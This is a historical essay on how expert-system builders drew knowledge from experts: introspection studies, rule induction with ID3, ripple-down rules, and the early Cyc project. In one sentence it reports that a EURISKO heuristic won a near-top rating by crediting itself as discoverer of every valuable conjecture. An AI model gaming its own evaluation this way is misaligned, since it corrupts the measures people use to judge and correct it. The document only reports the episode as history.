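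Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked why they did something often name a plausible cause, much as they would for someone else's behavior, instead of looking inward. When the researchers described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would influence a person in that situation, the outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' reports about themselves. If experts answer in the same way, a knowledge engineer who asks for reasons may get the field's accepted theory of good judgment instead of a description of how the expert actually judges.

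But the stockings are weaker evidence than they seem. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each shopper saw only one arrangement and so could not have observed the effect of position, which appears only when someone counts the choices of many people. Choosing among identical stockings is also a strange task, because any reason based on quality must be wrong, whereas an expert usually has real differences to judge.

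In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment, but not much else. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head while thinking aloud will mention the intermediate products, because they have to hold them in mind, but cannot describe how they recognized the figure 6. Ericsson and Simon argued that thinking aloud may slow people down but does not otherwise change how they solve a problem. Asking people to explain themselves does change how they solve it, because they must then look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered. Reports given afterwards can also be inaccurate, since people fill gaps in their memory with inference.

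Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked participants about causes after the event, and Ericsson and Simon would expect those reports to be the worst. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Together they support a fairly definite conclusion, that a knowledge engineer should ask experts what they are thinking while they work and not ask them why. The same distinction between reporting thoughts and explaining causes matters when language models describe their own reasoning.

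Practice makes many steps automatic, so experts no longer attend to them. A learner may therefore be able to report a step that an expert cannot, which is awkward for expert systems. Hoffman similarly observed that photo interpreters come to perceive so rapidly that they may use knowledge without being aware of it.

### Skill without a statable rule

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent showed in 1984 that people can become good at something without becoming better at describing it. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose the number of workers, and they had to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. Output depended on a rule that the experimenters did not reveal:

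output = 2 × workers − previous output + a small random amount

Output is in thousands of tons and workers are in hundreds. Suppose output is 6 and the participant, aiming for 9, hires 9. Without the random amount, the factory produces 18 − 6 = 12. If the participant keeps the same workforce, output falls to 18 − 12 = 6, then returns to 12, and keeps alternating. To get close to 9 from an output of 6, the participant must hire 7 or 8, and the right number changes with every turn.

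With practice, participants controlled the factory much better, but their answers to written questions about how it worked did not improve. Verbal instruction improved participants' answers but not their control of the factory. It did improve their control when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

Students who controlled a simulated factory for about an hour had far less experience than a physician with thirty years of practice, and failing a questionnaire doesn't prove that someone can't describe a skill. In 1989, William Stanley and colleagues gave people much more practice and asked them to instruct a partner. The instructions helped the partners somewhat, but people's own performance improved well before they could tell anyone else how to do the task. They could therefore put some of their knowledge into words, but only after a delay. This is closer to the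 experience of DENDRAL's chemist, who eventually stated rules that he couldn't at first.

### The Dreyfus brothers' argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been criticizing artificial intelligence since the 1960s. When companies began buying expert systems, many researchers felt that the market had answered critics like him, as Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalled. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that no program of this kind could reach real expertise. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

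1. Beginners follow explicit rules about features that anyone can recognize. A new driver, for instance, shifts gear at a certain speed.
2. With experience, people stop applying these rules. They recognize a situation as similar to ones they have met before, and they respond with what worked then.
3. Experts are therefore not following rules, even unconsciously.
4. An expert who has to state rules for a knowledge engineer goes back to the ones that beginners learn.
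5. A program built from those rules may become competent, but it will not perform like an expert.

They supported the second step with their own experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own, although the arithmetic should have left him no capacity to reason about the position.

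D'Agapeyeff, who made his living from rule-based systems, largely agreed with this step. He had found that experts match a situation to an action instead of searching through possibilities, and that their neat written justifications were a "courtesy unconnected with reality". He thought family doctors jump to a diagnosis and then check whether it fits.

The third step is much harder to defend. Kaplan's games show that a master can play well without conscious calculation, but not what the master does instead. People speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, and many linguists explain this by saying that speakers follow rules unconsciously. Simon explained chess similarly. He thought a master has stored tens of thousands of patterns, each linked to a promising move, and such a link is in effect an if-then rule. The brothers replied that nobody had produced the rules, and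 that a situation resembles an earlier one as a whole, not through a list of features. Neither side had an experiment that could settle this. The answer makes little practical difference to a knowledge engineer, because an expert who follows rules unconsciously still can't state them.

There is better evidence about the fourth step, but it is mixed. The miners' care about dirt and the £5,200 estate are exceptions that people learn on the job, not beginners' rules, and experts stated them when prompted by a program's mistakes or a practical setting. But the physicians who believed and followed MYCIN's rules without being able to justify them behaved much as the Dreyfuses would have predicted.

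The Dreyfuses' conclusion was too strong. MYCIN had already matched Stanford's specialists in a blind comparison. Gaines cites a later expert system at a fermentation plant run by the drug company Eli Lilly, which reliably reached the conclusions that a specialist named Phil would have drawn from the same data and saved him 40 hours a month. But both programs worked on narrow tasks, using information that somebody had already put into a suitable form. The Eli Lilly program also paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or was unsure. The Dreyfuses' argument is more convincing as an explanation of why expert systems were brittle. If experts handle an unusual case by seeing what it resembles, the rules they give for usual cases won't help with it.

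The argument also applies only to programs that rely on experts' stated rules. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special hardware to search huge numbers of positions. As Gaines noted, its play reveals little about how people play chess.

### Formulas that beat the judge

The researchers described so far treated expert judgment as the standard and had difficulty copying it. Other researchers compared experts' judgments with actual outcomes and found that very simple models of the experts often predicted those outcomes better than the experts themselves did.

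Lewis Goldberg published the central study in 1970. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged, from personality-test scores, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each of a patient's 11 scores by a weight and adds them up. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's judgments as closely as possible, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the formulas' results and the psychologists' judgments with the diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they were fitted to.

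Robyn Dawes assembled this and similar results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The table gives two of them as correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no relation. In the second study, members of an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants to graduate school, and faculty rated the same students some years later.

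| Prediction by | Psychosis or neurosis | Later ratings of graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Formulas fitted to the judges | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Formulas with random weights | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| A formula with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |

A model of a person's judgment can be more accurate than the person. In a small example, a tutor rates four applicants from a test score and an essay score. On average she gives the two scores equal weight, but she rates some applicants a point too low, perhaps because she is tired, and others a point too high.

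| Applicant | Test | Essay | Tutor's rating | Formula | Later grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Cora | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The linear formula that best fits her ratings is half the test score plus half the essay score. It misses the later grades by a total of two points, compared with her four, and it ranks Ann above Ben, which she failed to do. Fitting the formula only to her own ratings kept her policy, which was sound, and averaged out her inconsistency.

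This works only if her departures from the policy are mostly noise. If she had marked Dev down because she knew he had stopped attending school, the formula would have left out useful information. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this point in 1954 with the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. Goldberg's and Dawes's results suggest that, in the tasks they studied, experts' departures from their policies were mostly noise and rarely reflected this kind of knowledge. But the experts saw only the scores or the application file, so they had little chance to learn such facts.

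For the builders of expert systems, this meant that copying an expert was not always the right aim. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, suggested that where human experts are weak, a system based on the correct method might support or replace them. But someone still had to choose which items go into the formula and whether each one raises or lowers the result. Dawes thought this was the experts' real contribution, and collecting it takes much less interviewing than MYCIN needed.

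The third row of the table is strong evidence against treating the fitted weights as a statement of the judge's reasons. For the formulas in that row, Dawes drew the weights at random, keeping only their direction, and these formulas did as well as the fitted ones in the first study and better in the second. When several measures tend to rise and fall together, very different weights give almost the same predictions, so a good fit is weak evidence of which weights the judge used.

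The formula may not even identify what the judge was looking at. Suppose that the tutor never follows the argument of an essay and responds only to neat handwriting, and that in these four cases neatness would get the same scores as the essay (6, 6, 4 and 4). Her ratings and the formula would not change. "Half test, half essay" would reproduce her judgments as well as before, but it would not be a faithful explanation, one that describes what produced them. The tutor might sincerely offer the same explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings. However many applicants like these she rated, the mistake would not show until she rated an excellent essay in terrible handwriting.

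## Rules from examples and from corrections, 1979 to today

Goldberg's formulas reproduced psychologists' judgments without anyone asking the psychologists for their reasons. Builders of expert systems could similarly collect an expert's decisions and have a program work out rules that lead to the same answers. Donald Michie argued for this in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), using an example from the psychologist Michael Posner. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but needs several minutes to write the letters onto a drawing of the keyboard, and often finds a letter only by trying to type it. Recording the typing is therefore a better way to learn where the keys are than interviewing the typist.

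### How ID3 chooses a question

Induction means deriving general rules from particular cases. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, recalled asking a class at Stanford in 1978 to write a program that would learn to classify chess positions from examples. His Edinburgh laboratory thought the problem too complex to program by hand. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried the exercise and developed ID3, building on a method that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in 1966. Quinlan described ID3 in 1979.

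ID3 produces a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. Every path through the tree is an if-then rule. Suppose a gardener has kept notes on eight houseplants with yellow leaves and knows which of them were overwatered:

| Plant | Soil | Drainage hole | Room | Overwatered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | no | cold | yes |
| 2 | wet | no | warm | yes |
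| 3 | wet | no | warm | yes |
| 4 | wet | no | cold | yes |
| 5 | wet | yes | cold | no |
| 6 | dry | no | warm | no |
| 7 | dry | no | cold | no |
| 8 | dry | yes | warm | no |

ID3 asks first the question that removes the most uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a share p of the plants in a group are overwatered, the group's entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

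The entropy is 1 when half the plants are overwatered, as in the full table, and 0 when all or none of them are. For each question, ID3 groups the plants by their answers, works out the entropy of each group and averages the results, giving larger groups more weight.

| Question | Overwatered plants in each group | Average entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | wet: 4 of 5; dry: 0 of 3 | 5/8 × 0.72 + 3/8 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
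| Drainage hole | no: 4 of 6; yes: 0 of 2 | 6/8 × 0.92 + 2/8 × 0 = 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Room | cold: 2 of 4; warm: 2 of 4 | 4/8 × 1 + 4/8 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The tree tests the soil first. None of the plants in dry soil is overwatered, so that branch needs no further tests. ID3 repeats the calculation for the five plants in wet soil and finds that the drainage hole perfectly separates the overwatered ones from the rest, so the finished tree doesn't include the room.

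The gardener still had to decide which columns to fill in, even without having to state a rule. Suppose a ninth plant, in wet soil and a cold room, in a pot without a drainage hole, is a healthy bog plant whose leaves turn yellow every autumn. Its row is identical to those of plants 1 and 4, but the answer is different, so no tree can get all three right until somebody adds a column for the kind of plant.

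A column with too many different values also causes trouble. If the gardener recorded the date of purchase, and all eight dates differed, that question would split the table into eight groups of one and remove the full one bit of uncertainty, but it would be useless for the next plant. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes a medical case in which the calculation ranked the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, above questions that specialists considered more relevant. One remedy was to allow only questions with two possible answers.

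For large collections, ID3 built a tree from a small sample, looked for cases that the tree got wrong, added some of them to the sample and started again. Quinlan found that a few rounds were enough for as many as 30,000 cases. Errors in the records were a bigger problem than the size of the collection. In one chess task with 39 yes-or-no features, he corrupted the data until positions averaged about one wrong value each, and the trees misclassified 12 percent of positions.

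### Rules that beat the expert's own

The best-known comparison of induction with interviewing concerned diseased soybeans in Illinois. Richard Chilausky, Barry Jacobsen and Ryszard Michalski published the first results in 1976. They chose 19 common diseases and described each plant by 35 features. Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialized in soybeans, helped write one set of rules. A program of Michalski's derived another set from 307 plants with confirmed diagnoses. Michie gave the results on 376 new plants:

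| Rules | Accuracy | Plants misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen's first version | 83% | about 64 |
| Jacobsen's improved version | 93% | about 26 |
| Derived from examples | over 99% | 1 |

Jacobsen then adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. In 1980, Michalski and Chilausky made a more detailed comparison, using new material and more than one source of expert knowledge. Shapiro reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) that the induced rules again performed better and that people could read them reasonably well.

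The 83 percent figure measures the rules Jacobsen managed to state, not his skill at diagnosing diseased plants. He may well have diagnosed more of the 376 cases correctly himself. The gap between his two versions also shows that he could state considerably more after seeing where his first rules failed. Even so, the improved version made about 26 times as many mistakes as the induced rules, which is strong evidence that a good expert's stated rules can leave out much of what the cases contain.

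B. P. Bloomfield, a critic of the method, asked why experts who cannot explain their expertise should be any better at choosing examples of it. Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction* that experience had repeatedly shown that they were, and cited the soybean study. That study does not quite answer him, because it used records of plants with confirmed diagnoses rather than examples that an expert made up to teach a program. Alen Shapiro's work on chess under Michie at Edinburgh is a better test.

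### Explicit rules that nobody could read

Quinlan had gone on to a harder version of the Stanford problem. In an endgame of king and rook against king and knight, the program had to decide whether the side with the rook could force checkmate or capture the knight within three single moves. Chess masters took up to half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally got it wrong. Quinlan spent months writing a program for it by hand. After people had worked out 49 features for describing a position, ID3 built a decision tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds, and the tree ran five times as fast as his program.

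But when Michie and his colleagues showed the tree to a chess master, it was "just a total blackout", and the master could not make sense of any part of it. The knowledge was explicit, in that anyone could inspect the written questions, and every answer was correct. It was still not understandable, because a person could not see how the questions were related or why they led to the answer. Researchers who later extracted rules from neural networks had the same difficulty.

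Shapiro thought the trees would make sense if people first divided the problem as a chess player would. He tested this on an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and the program had to decide which of them White could win.

Two students and Shapiro, none of them strong players, broke the problem into smaller ones, such as whether Black can delay the pawn by giving check. ID3 then built a separate tree for each, using at most seven questions. The top tree runs as follows:

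1. If White can safely capture the rook, White wins.
2. Otherwise, if Black has a simple way to delay the new queen, White does not win.
3. Otherwise, if Black controls the square where the pawn will become a queen, White does not win.
4. Otherwise, if White is in stalemate, with no legal move, White does not win.
5. Otherwise, if Black threatens a certain delayed attack on the king and new queen, White does not win.
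6. Otherwise, White wins.

Question 2 has a tree of its own, with further trees beneath it. The experts made up the examples, and a US master, Danny Kopec, supplied more, trying to make the rules fail. Shapiro saved the trees at each stage and later checked them against a complete list of correct answers.

| Stage | Examples so far | Positions wrong (of 209,718) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
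| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

This is a good answer to Bloomfield, although the experts' misclassified examples were a major annoyance. The first stage took four person-weeks and got 99.1 percent of positions right, and correcting nearly all of the rest took another six person-weeks.

Shapiro also had ID3 build single trees for the whole problem. Fifty of these were completely correct. They had 96 branching points and endpoints on average, compared with 108 in his nine small trees, and took about 15 percent less computation to run. The large trees were unreadable because their questions did not follow a player's plan, and making them smaller would not have solved that. Dividing the problem also added knowledge that the examples lacked. Building the nine trees took only 61 examples, but single trees built from the same 61 were right on only 72 percent of positions, compared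 with 62 percent for answering "White wins" every time.

Shapiro rated readability only roughly, as poor, good or excellent. His readable trees also depend on questions written as program code, averaging about 15 statements each. One question is whether the white king can control the square from which the rook will attack. A player understands the question immediately but has to trust 33 statements of code to answer it correctly.

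A tree can also give a correct answer with a misleading explanation. The experts had supplied a question about whether White was already in checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other questions happened to give the right answer in those positions. In one of them, the program's explanation would be that White could not win because being in check delayed the pawn, when White had already been checkmated. This accurately described what the program had done, but no player would accept it as the reason. Shapiro wanted to let experts add their own requirements, such as that the tree must include the checkmate question.

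To show why readability matters, he cited a Dutch steel mill whose productivity fell abruptly in 1975, after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs. They stood back until something was clearly going wrong, and by then it was too late to prevent the loss.

### Induction in industry

Companies soon sold programs based on ID3. In a letter that Quinlan cited, Westinghouse credited one of them with raising revenue by more than $10 million a year in a nuclear fuel application. A program called WILLARD forecast severe thunderstorms using thirty small sets of rules derived from about 140 examples. Another, EARL, diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers for an insurance company and matched its expert's diagnosis in all 30 test cases. Both programs used a hierarchy like Shapiro's and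 could explain their conclusions.

By 1990, according to Michie, the largest expert system in the world was BMT, which the company Brainware had installed for Siemens in 1989. It had more than 30,000 rules, and he thought nobody could feasibly have built it by interviewing experts. At four rules a day, the rate for a first draft, 30,000 rules would take about 30 person-years, less than Digital had used on XCON. Michie's claim is convincing only at MYCIN's slower rate of about four tested rules a week, at which one team would need 150 years.

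Michie did not report how much work BMT took, but he gave a general rate for such projects of more than 100 lines of installed code per programmer per day. That is fast, but a line of code is not a rule, and a program can generate thousands of rules from a table without anyone learning much from each. Michie was also a director of a company that sold induction software. The successes in industry are good evidence that the method was useful, but weak evidence of how much labor it saved.

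### Ripple-down rules

Induction can speed up the first version, but someone still has to change the rules when the program gets a new case wrong. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen faced this problem in Australia while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a medical expert system. According to UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, they argued that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, only justify it, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it.

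This suggests a different way of collecting rules. The program runs on real cases, and the expert reads its conclusions. When one is wrong, the expert gives the right conclusion and names a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that led to the existing rule. The program stores the new rule as an exception to the old one, together with the case that prompted it, and checks the new rule only when the old one has applied.

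Suppose a gardener starts with a fern and rule 1: if the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, the plant is overwatered. Three corrections follow.

- A pitcher plant has yellow leaves and wet soil, so the program concludes that it is overwatered. The gardener disagrees because this is a bog plant and the fern was not. Rule 2 becomes an exception to rule 1: if it is a bog plant, the yellowing is normal.
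- A second pitcher plant also has yellow leaves and wet soil, and rule 2 dismisses the yellowing as normal. The gardener points out that the owner uses hard tap water, while the first one got rainwater. Rule 3 becomes an exception to rule 2: if the owner uses hard tap water, minerals are harming the plant.
- A palm has yellow leaves and dry soil. Rule 1 does not apply, and the program has nothing to offer. The gardener adds rule 4, which the program tries only when rule 1 fails: if the leaves are yellow and the soil is dry, the plant needs water.

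If another bog plant arrives in wet soil and its owner uses hard tap water, the program applies rule 1, then its exception, then the exception to that, and gives the last conclusion it reaches. The gardener could write rule 3 without thinking about ferns or palms because the program never tries it on them. XCON's maintainers had to consider how each new rule might compete with thousands of others.

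With this method, the same knowledge sometimes has to be entered more than once. Hard tap water also yellows azalea leaves, but an azalea in wet soil never reaches rule 3, because it is not a bog plant. The program will diagnose overwatering until the gardener adds a second rule about tap water.

Compton and Jansen's claim that experts can *never* explain how they reach a conclusion is too strong, given Ericsson and Simon's evidence on thinking aloud. But their method only requires experts to tell two cases apart, which is much easier than describing a whole procedure. The method also works when an expert's justification is poor. If the gardener had said that the first pitcher plant was fine because it was autumn, the rule would have failed on a healthy pitcher plant in spring, and the gardener could have corrected it then. The finished rules therefore record how an expert justified each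 correction, which may not be how the expert recognized the mistake.

Medical laboratories suited this approach because a specialist was often reading the reports anyway. In *Ripple down rules*, Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) thought that interpreting laboratory results was the most successful use of medical expert systems, but that acquiring and maintaining the knowledge was a major problem even there. Their solution was to build the system through the same corrections that maintained it. In PEIRS, a system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney that added interpretive comments to laboratory reports, the pathologists wrote the rules themselves, as MYCIN's builders had hoped physicians would.

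Compton's *Publications* lists a 2021 book on the method, written with Byeong Kang and subtitled *The Alternative to Machine Learning*. The method and machine learning differ most when there are few cases. The fern and the first pitcher plant differ in size, age, position and much else. A gardener can tell which difference matters, but ID3 could not work it out from two plants. With hundreds of reliable cases, as in the soybean study, a program may find distinctions that the expert would never have offered.

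### Mistakes that nobody notices

Corrections can improve a program only if someone recognizes its mistakes. In Shapiro's endgame, recognizing them was much harder than repairing them. After Kopec had done his best to break the rules, they still got 15 positions wrong. Once Shapiro had the complete list of answers, correcting all 15 took less than two hours. A pathologist has no such list and is likely to miss a comment that is wrong but plausible, especially after months in which nearly every comment has been right.

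Coverage also grows only with the cases that come in. If a laboratory issues 500 reports a day and a disorder appears in one report out of 50,000, its specialists will see an example about once every 100 days, and the program will have no rule for it until then. Induction from old records has the same weakness because, as Quinlan noted, the records may contain no uncommon cases. He thought examples prepared by an expert could fill such gaps. Interviews can also fill them, as with MYCIN's rules for rare circumstances.

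*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposed that a program should recognize when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. Under this proposal, a system that was usually right would occasionally warn users to check its output, which could direct a specialist's attention to the few reports most likely to need it. But a program can recognize a case as unusual only from the features that people have chosen to record. If the gardener's notes leave out the kind of plant, the program can't distinguish a pitcher plant with yellow leaves in wet soil from the fern.

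## Cyc's plan and design, 1984–1995

An expert system's knowledge base held only what people had written for its own task, so the system could not guess, as a gardener who had never seen a pitcher plant might, that a plant from a bog tolerates wet soil. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted to write down the general knowledge behind such guesses once, in a form that any program could use. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began to enter it by hand in a project they called Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

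### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat had first hoped to do without knowledge engineers by having programs discover knowledge for themselves. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. It kept a list of tasks, worked on the most promising one and added new concepts and tasks. One heuristic was to examine inputs that give a function an extreme result. For the function that lists a number's divisors, these include numbers with very few divisors, such as the primes, which have exactly two. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour, along with theorems such as the unique factorization of numbers into primes.

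AM found less the longer it ran. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that it apparently could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. One possible remedy was to make heuristics another subject for AM to explore, but this proved much harder than Lenat expected. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, and it made new ones by changing old ones slightly. Lisp is close to mathematics, so the results were often meaningful. For example, a program for multiplication becomes a program for squaring if it receives the same number twice. Heuristics in Lisp were large blocks of code, and Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of change almost always made them useless or worse.

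Lenat's second program, EURISKO, therefore spread each heuristic over dozens of labeled parts, so that changing one part usually produced another sensible heuristic. Lenat tried it in eight fields. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how the program fought simulated battles and adjusted its fleets after each one. For instance, after the battles showed how easily armor protects a ship against energy guns, it lowered the guns' worth from 500 to 100. EURISKO's fleets won the 1981 and 1982 tournaments, but Lenat had checked its work every morning and thrown out bad heuristics. He took 60 percent of the credit for the first win.

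EURISKO needed that supervision. One of its heuristics earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat had hoped EURISKO would improve its own control code, but every attempt produced bugs, which he blamed partly on its limited knowledge of programming. Like AM, it eventually stopped finding anything new.

Lenat came to believe that people avoid this kind of exhaustion because they know so much about the world and can draw on all of it for analogies. Neither program gave him much evidence for that. In print, he had attributed AM's success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and it is not obvious that knowing about hospitals would help a program stuck in number theory. The two programs did show that cleverly chosen heuristics were not enough. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had made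 super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

### The case for entering common sense by hand

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd opened their plan, *CYC* (1985), with McCarthy's complaint that expert systems lacked common sense. They argued that this one deficiency caused both the systems' brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Lenat and colleagues wrote that when specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge. Some of it is in encyclopedias, and some is too obvious to be there, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. People also borrow from distant fields. A doctor who is stuck might think of treatment as a war, and then consider containing the infection or taking a small risk to learn how it behaves. Lenat and colleagues admitted that it was hard to find examples that did not look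 contrived. They mentioned Edison, whose motion picture camera started out looking like a phonograph.

*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later overview of Cyc, describes the same problem in a program for skin diseases. The program's rules are useless for anything but skin, and it lacks heuristics such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases", which could stop it from treating a case outside its field as a skin disease.

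The argument about the bottleneck starts from Marvin Minsky's idea that people take in new information by finding something similar they already know and recording the differences. This sometimes goes wrong, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. But it means that the more someone knows, the more easily they learn something new. Builders of expert systems already did something similar by copying and editing existing rules, but with only a couple of hundred rules to copy from, they seldom found a close match.

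Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a program could not learn much from examples or by reading until it knew a great deal, because learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows and even simple sentences are ambiguous to a reader without background knowledge. He also claimed that statistics could not resolve such ambiguities, a claim later tested by language models. Since the program would need to learn in order to acquire that background knowledge, Lenat planned to have people enter the first million or so statements by hand. After that, he expected the program to collect further knowledge largely by itself.

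This argument shows that a learner has to start with some knowledge. It doesn't show how much is needed or that people have to write it down as statements. Children learn to understand speech without anyone listing a million facts for them. No one had evidence that learning would speed up sharply once the knowledge base reached a particular size, and Lenat saw no way to find out except to build it.

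### One medical rule and its hidden exceptions

Lenat and colleagues illustrated the benefit with the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has *x*. People find the rule sensible because they know what doctors, patients and questions are. An ordinary expert system has no information about what these words mean, so the rule might as well read "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)".

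The rule fails if the patient lies. A knowledge engineer can add an exception for topics that people lie about, but then somebody has to list the topics and revise the list as social attitudes change. In the Cyc version, the person who enters the rule must first connect its terms to concepts that Cyc already has. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communication and also involves memory. The entries for communicating and remembering include conditions for success. By negating these, Cyc can work out how the rule might fail:

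| General condition | What can go wrong in the interview |
|---|---|
| The listener understands the message | The patient misunderstands the question, or the doctor misunderstands the answer |
| The speaker wants to convey it | The doctor does not want to ask the real question, or the patient does not want to give the true answer |
| Memory is accurate | The patient misremembers the facts, or the doctor misremembers what the answer meant |

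The entries that produce these six exceptions would produce similar ones for a police interview or a job application, so nobody had to write a set specifically for medicine. Cyc could also judge it unlikely that the doctor was hiding the real question, because the doctor is providing the patient a service.

A program with a list of possible failures still needs evidence of which one has occurred. If the list includes patients lying, for example, the program needs some sign that a particular patient is lying. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that the list also has no natural end, since one can always analyze an action one level deeper and find less likely ways for it to fail.

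### The encyclopedia plan

The project was too big for a professor and a few students. In 1982, American technology companies that feared Japanese competition had founded a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). According to Stanford Magazine, its members included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, and they had plenty of money for long-term work. Lenat moved to MCC in Austin, Texas, in 1984.

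The 1985 plan used a one-volume desk encyclopedia to measure what there was to know. Lenat and colleagues estimated that its articles fell into about 400 types. They counted two articles as the same type if a person could easily turn the entry for one into an entry for the other, as with lions and tigers but not cheese and cheesemaking. The small group of researchers would first encode one article of each type, about 1,000 paragraphs. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would then add the other 99 percent by copying and editing existing entries. To enter Britannia metal, for instance, they would copy the entry for pewter and change what was different.

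The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and the team thought a paragraph a day was a conservative rate. At that rate the work would take 30,000 person-days, or 150 person-years at 200 working days a year, so about 25 people could finish it in the six years allowed. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, with nine times as many articles that were five times as long, would have taken 6,750 person-years.

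These figures assumed that articles would need fewer new common-sense entries as the program grew. In the fall of 1985, an average article still required dozens before the program could interpret its facts. The team guessed that this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles once it had entered a few thousand. At that rate, the remaining articles would need fewer than 3,000 more entries. At two dozen per article, they would need about 700,000, and entering them would take far more skill than copying and editing. Lenat and colleagues saw this risk and wrote that if the need for new entries did not level off, that would itself be an interesting finding about common sense.

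They also assumed that researchers already understood enough about representing knowledge, and that nobody had yet done the work. They wanted the slow step to be deciding what to enter, not typing it or finding where it belonged. To help people navigate the growing knowledge base, they were adding three-dimensional graphics, a helmet-mounted display and finger sensors.

### What writers leave out

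The encyclopedia the Cyc team used describes coke as a hard, gray, porous fuel that remains after coal is heated without air, and mentions its use in extracting metal from ore. Encoding this took only a few entries. The team then wrote down what the writer had assumed readers knew. For example, each half of a split piece of coke is still coke, people use up fuel when they release its energy, and nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke were worth more than the coal.

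Readers also use such assumptions to connect sentences. McCarthy had given the team this pair: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. The second inference depends on knowing that news of famous people spreads, especially to their allies and enemies. To explain why it spreads, the team had to work out why people like to hear news and to be the one who brings it, and they ended up entering a hierarchy of human goals. They had not expected common sense to include so much economics and psychology.

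Common sense is an unusual subject for elicitation because the people entering it are themselves the experts. Lenat and his colleagues thought introspection was adequate, provided they went through articles sentence by sentence. But people easily overlook things that nobody needs to say. To guard against this, the team wrote questions that a reader of each article should be able to answer. If Cyc got one wrong, they looked for the missing fact or method of reasoning.

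The 1985 plan called for both the facts an encyclopedia states and those it leaves unstated. By 1990 the team was concentrating on the unstated facts, a change Lenat described as a move from the black ink to the white space around it. The change made sense because a program with common sense might one day read the encyclopedia for itself. But it also took away the project's measure of progress, because an encyclopedia has a finite number of articles and nobody has a list of everything its writers left out.

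Estimates of the final size varied. *Cyc*, a 1990 article by Lenat, R. V. Guha and three colleagues, aimed for a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms, or basic statements. Lenat and Guha nevertheless argued in *CYC*, published the same year, that the project might conclude in another five years.

### Terms, assertions and CycL

Before people can enter a sentence, they have to decide what it means. The team read in the encyclopedia's article on grebes, a family of water birds, that grebes have small wings. This could mean small compared with a meter stick, with the wings of most water birds, or with the rest of the grebe. Lenat and colleagues counted six readings and gave Cyc a separate way to express each one. The correct reading, which was the most complicated, was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than a typical water bird's.

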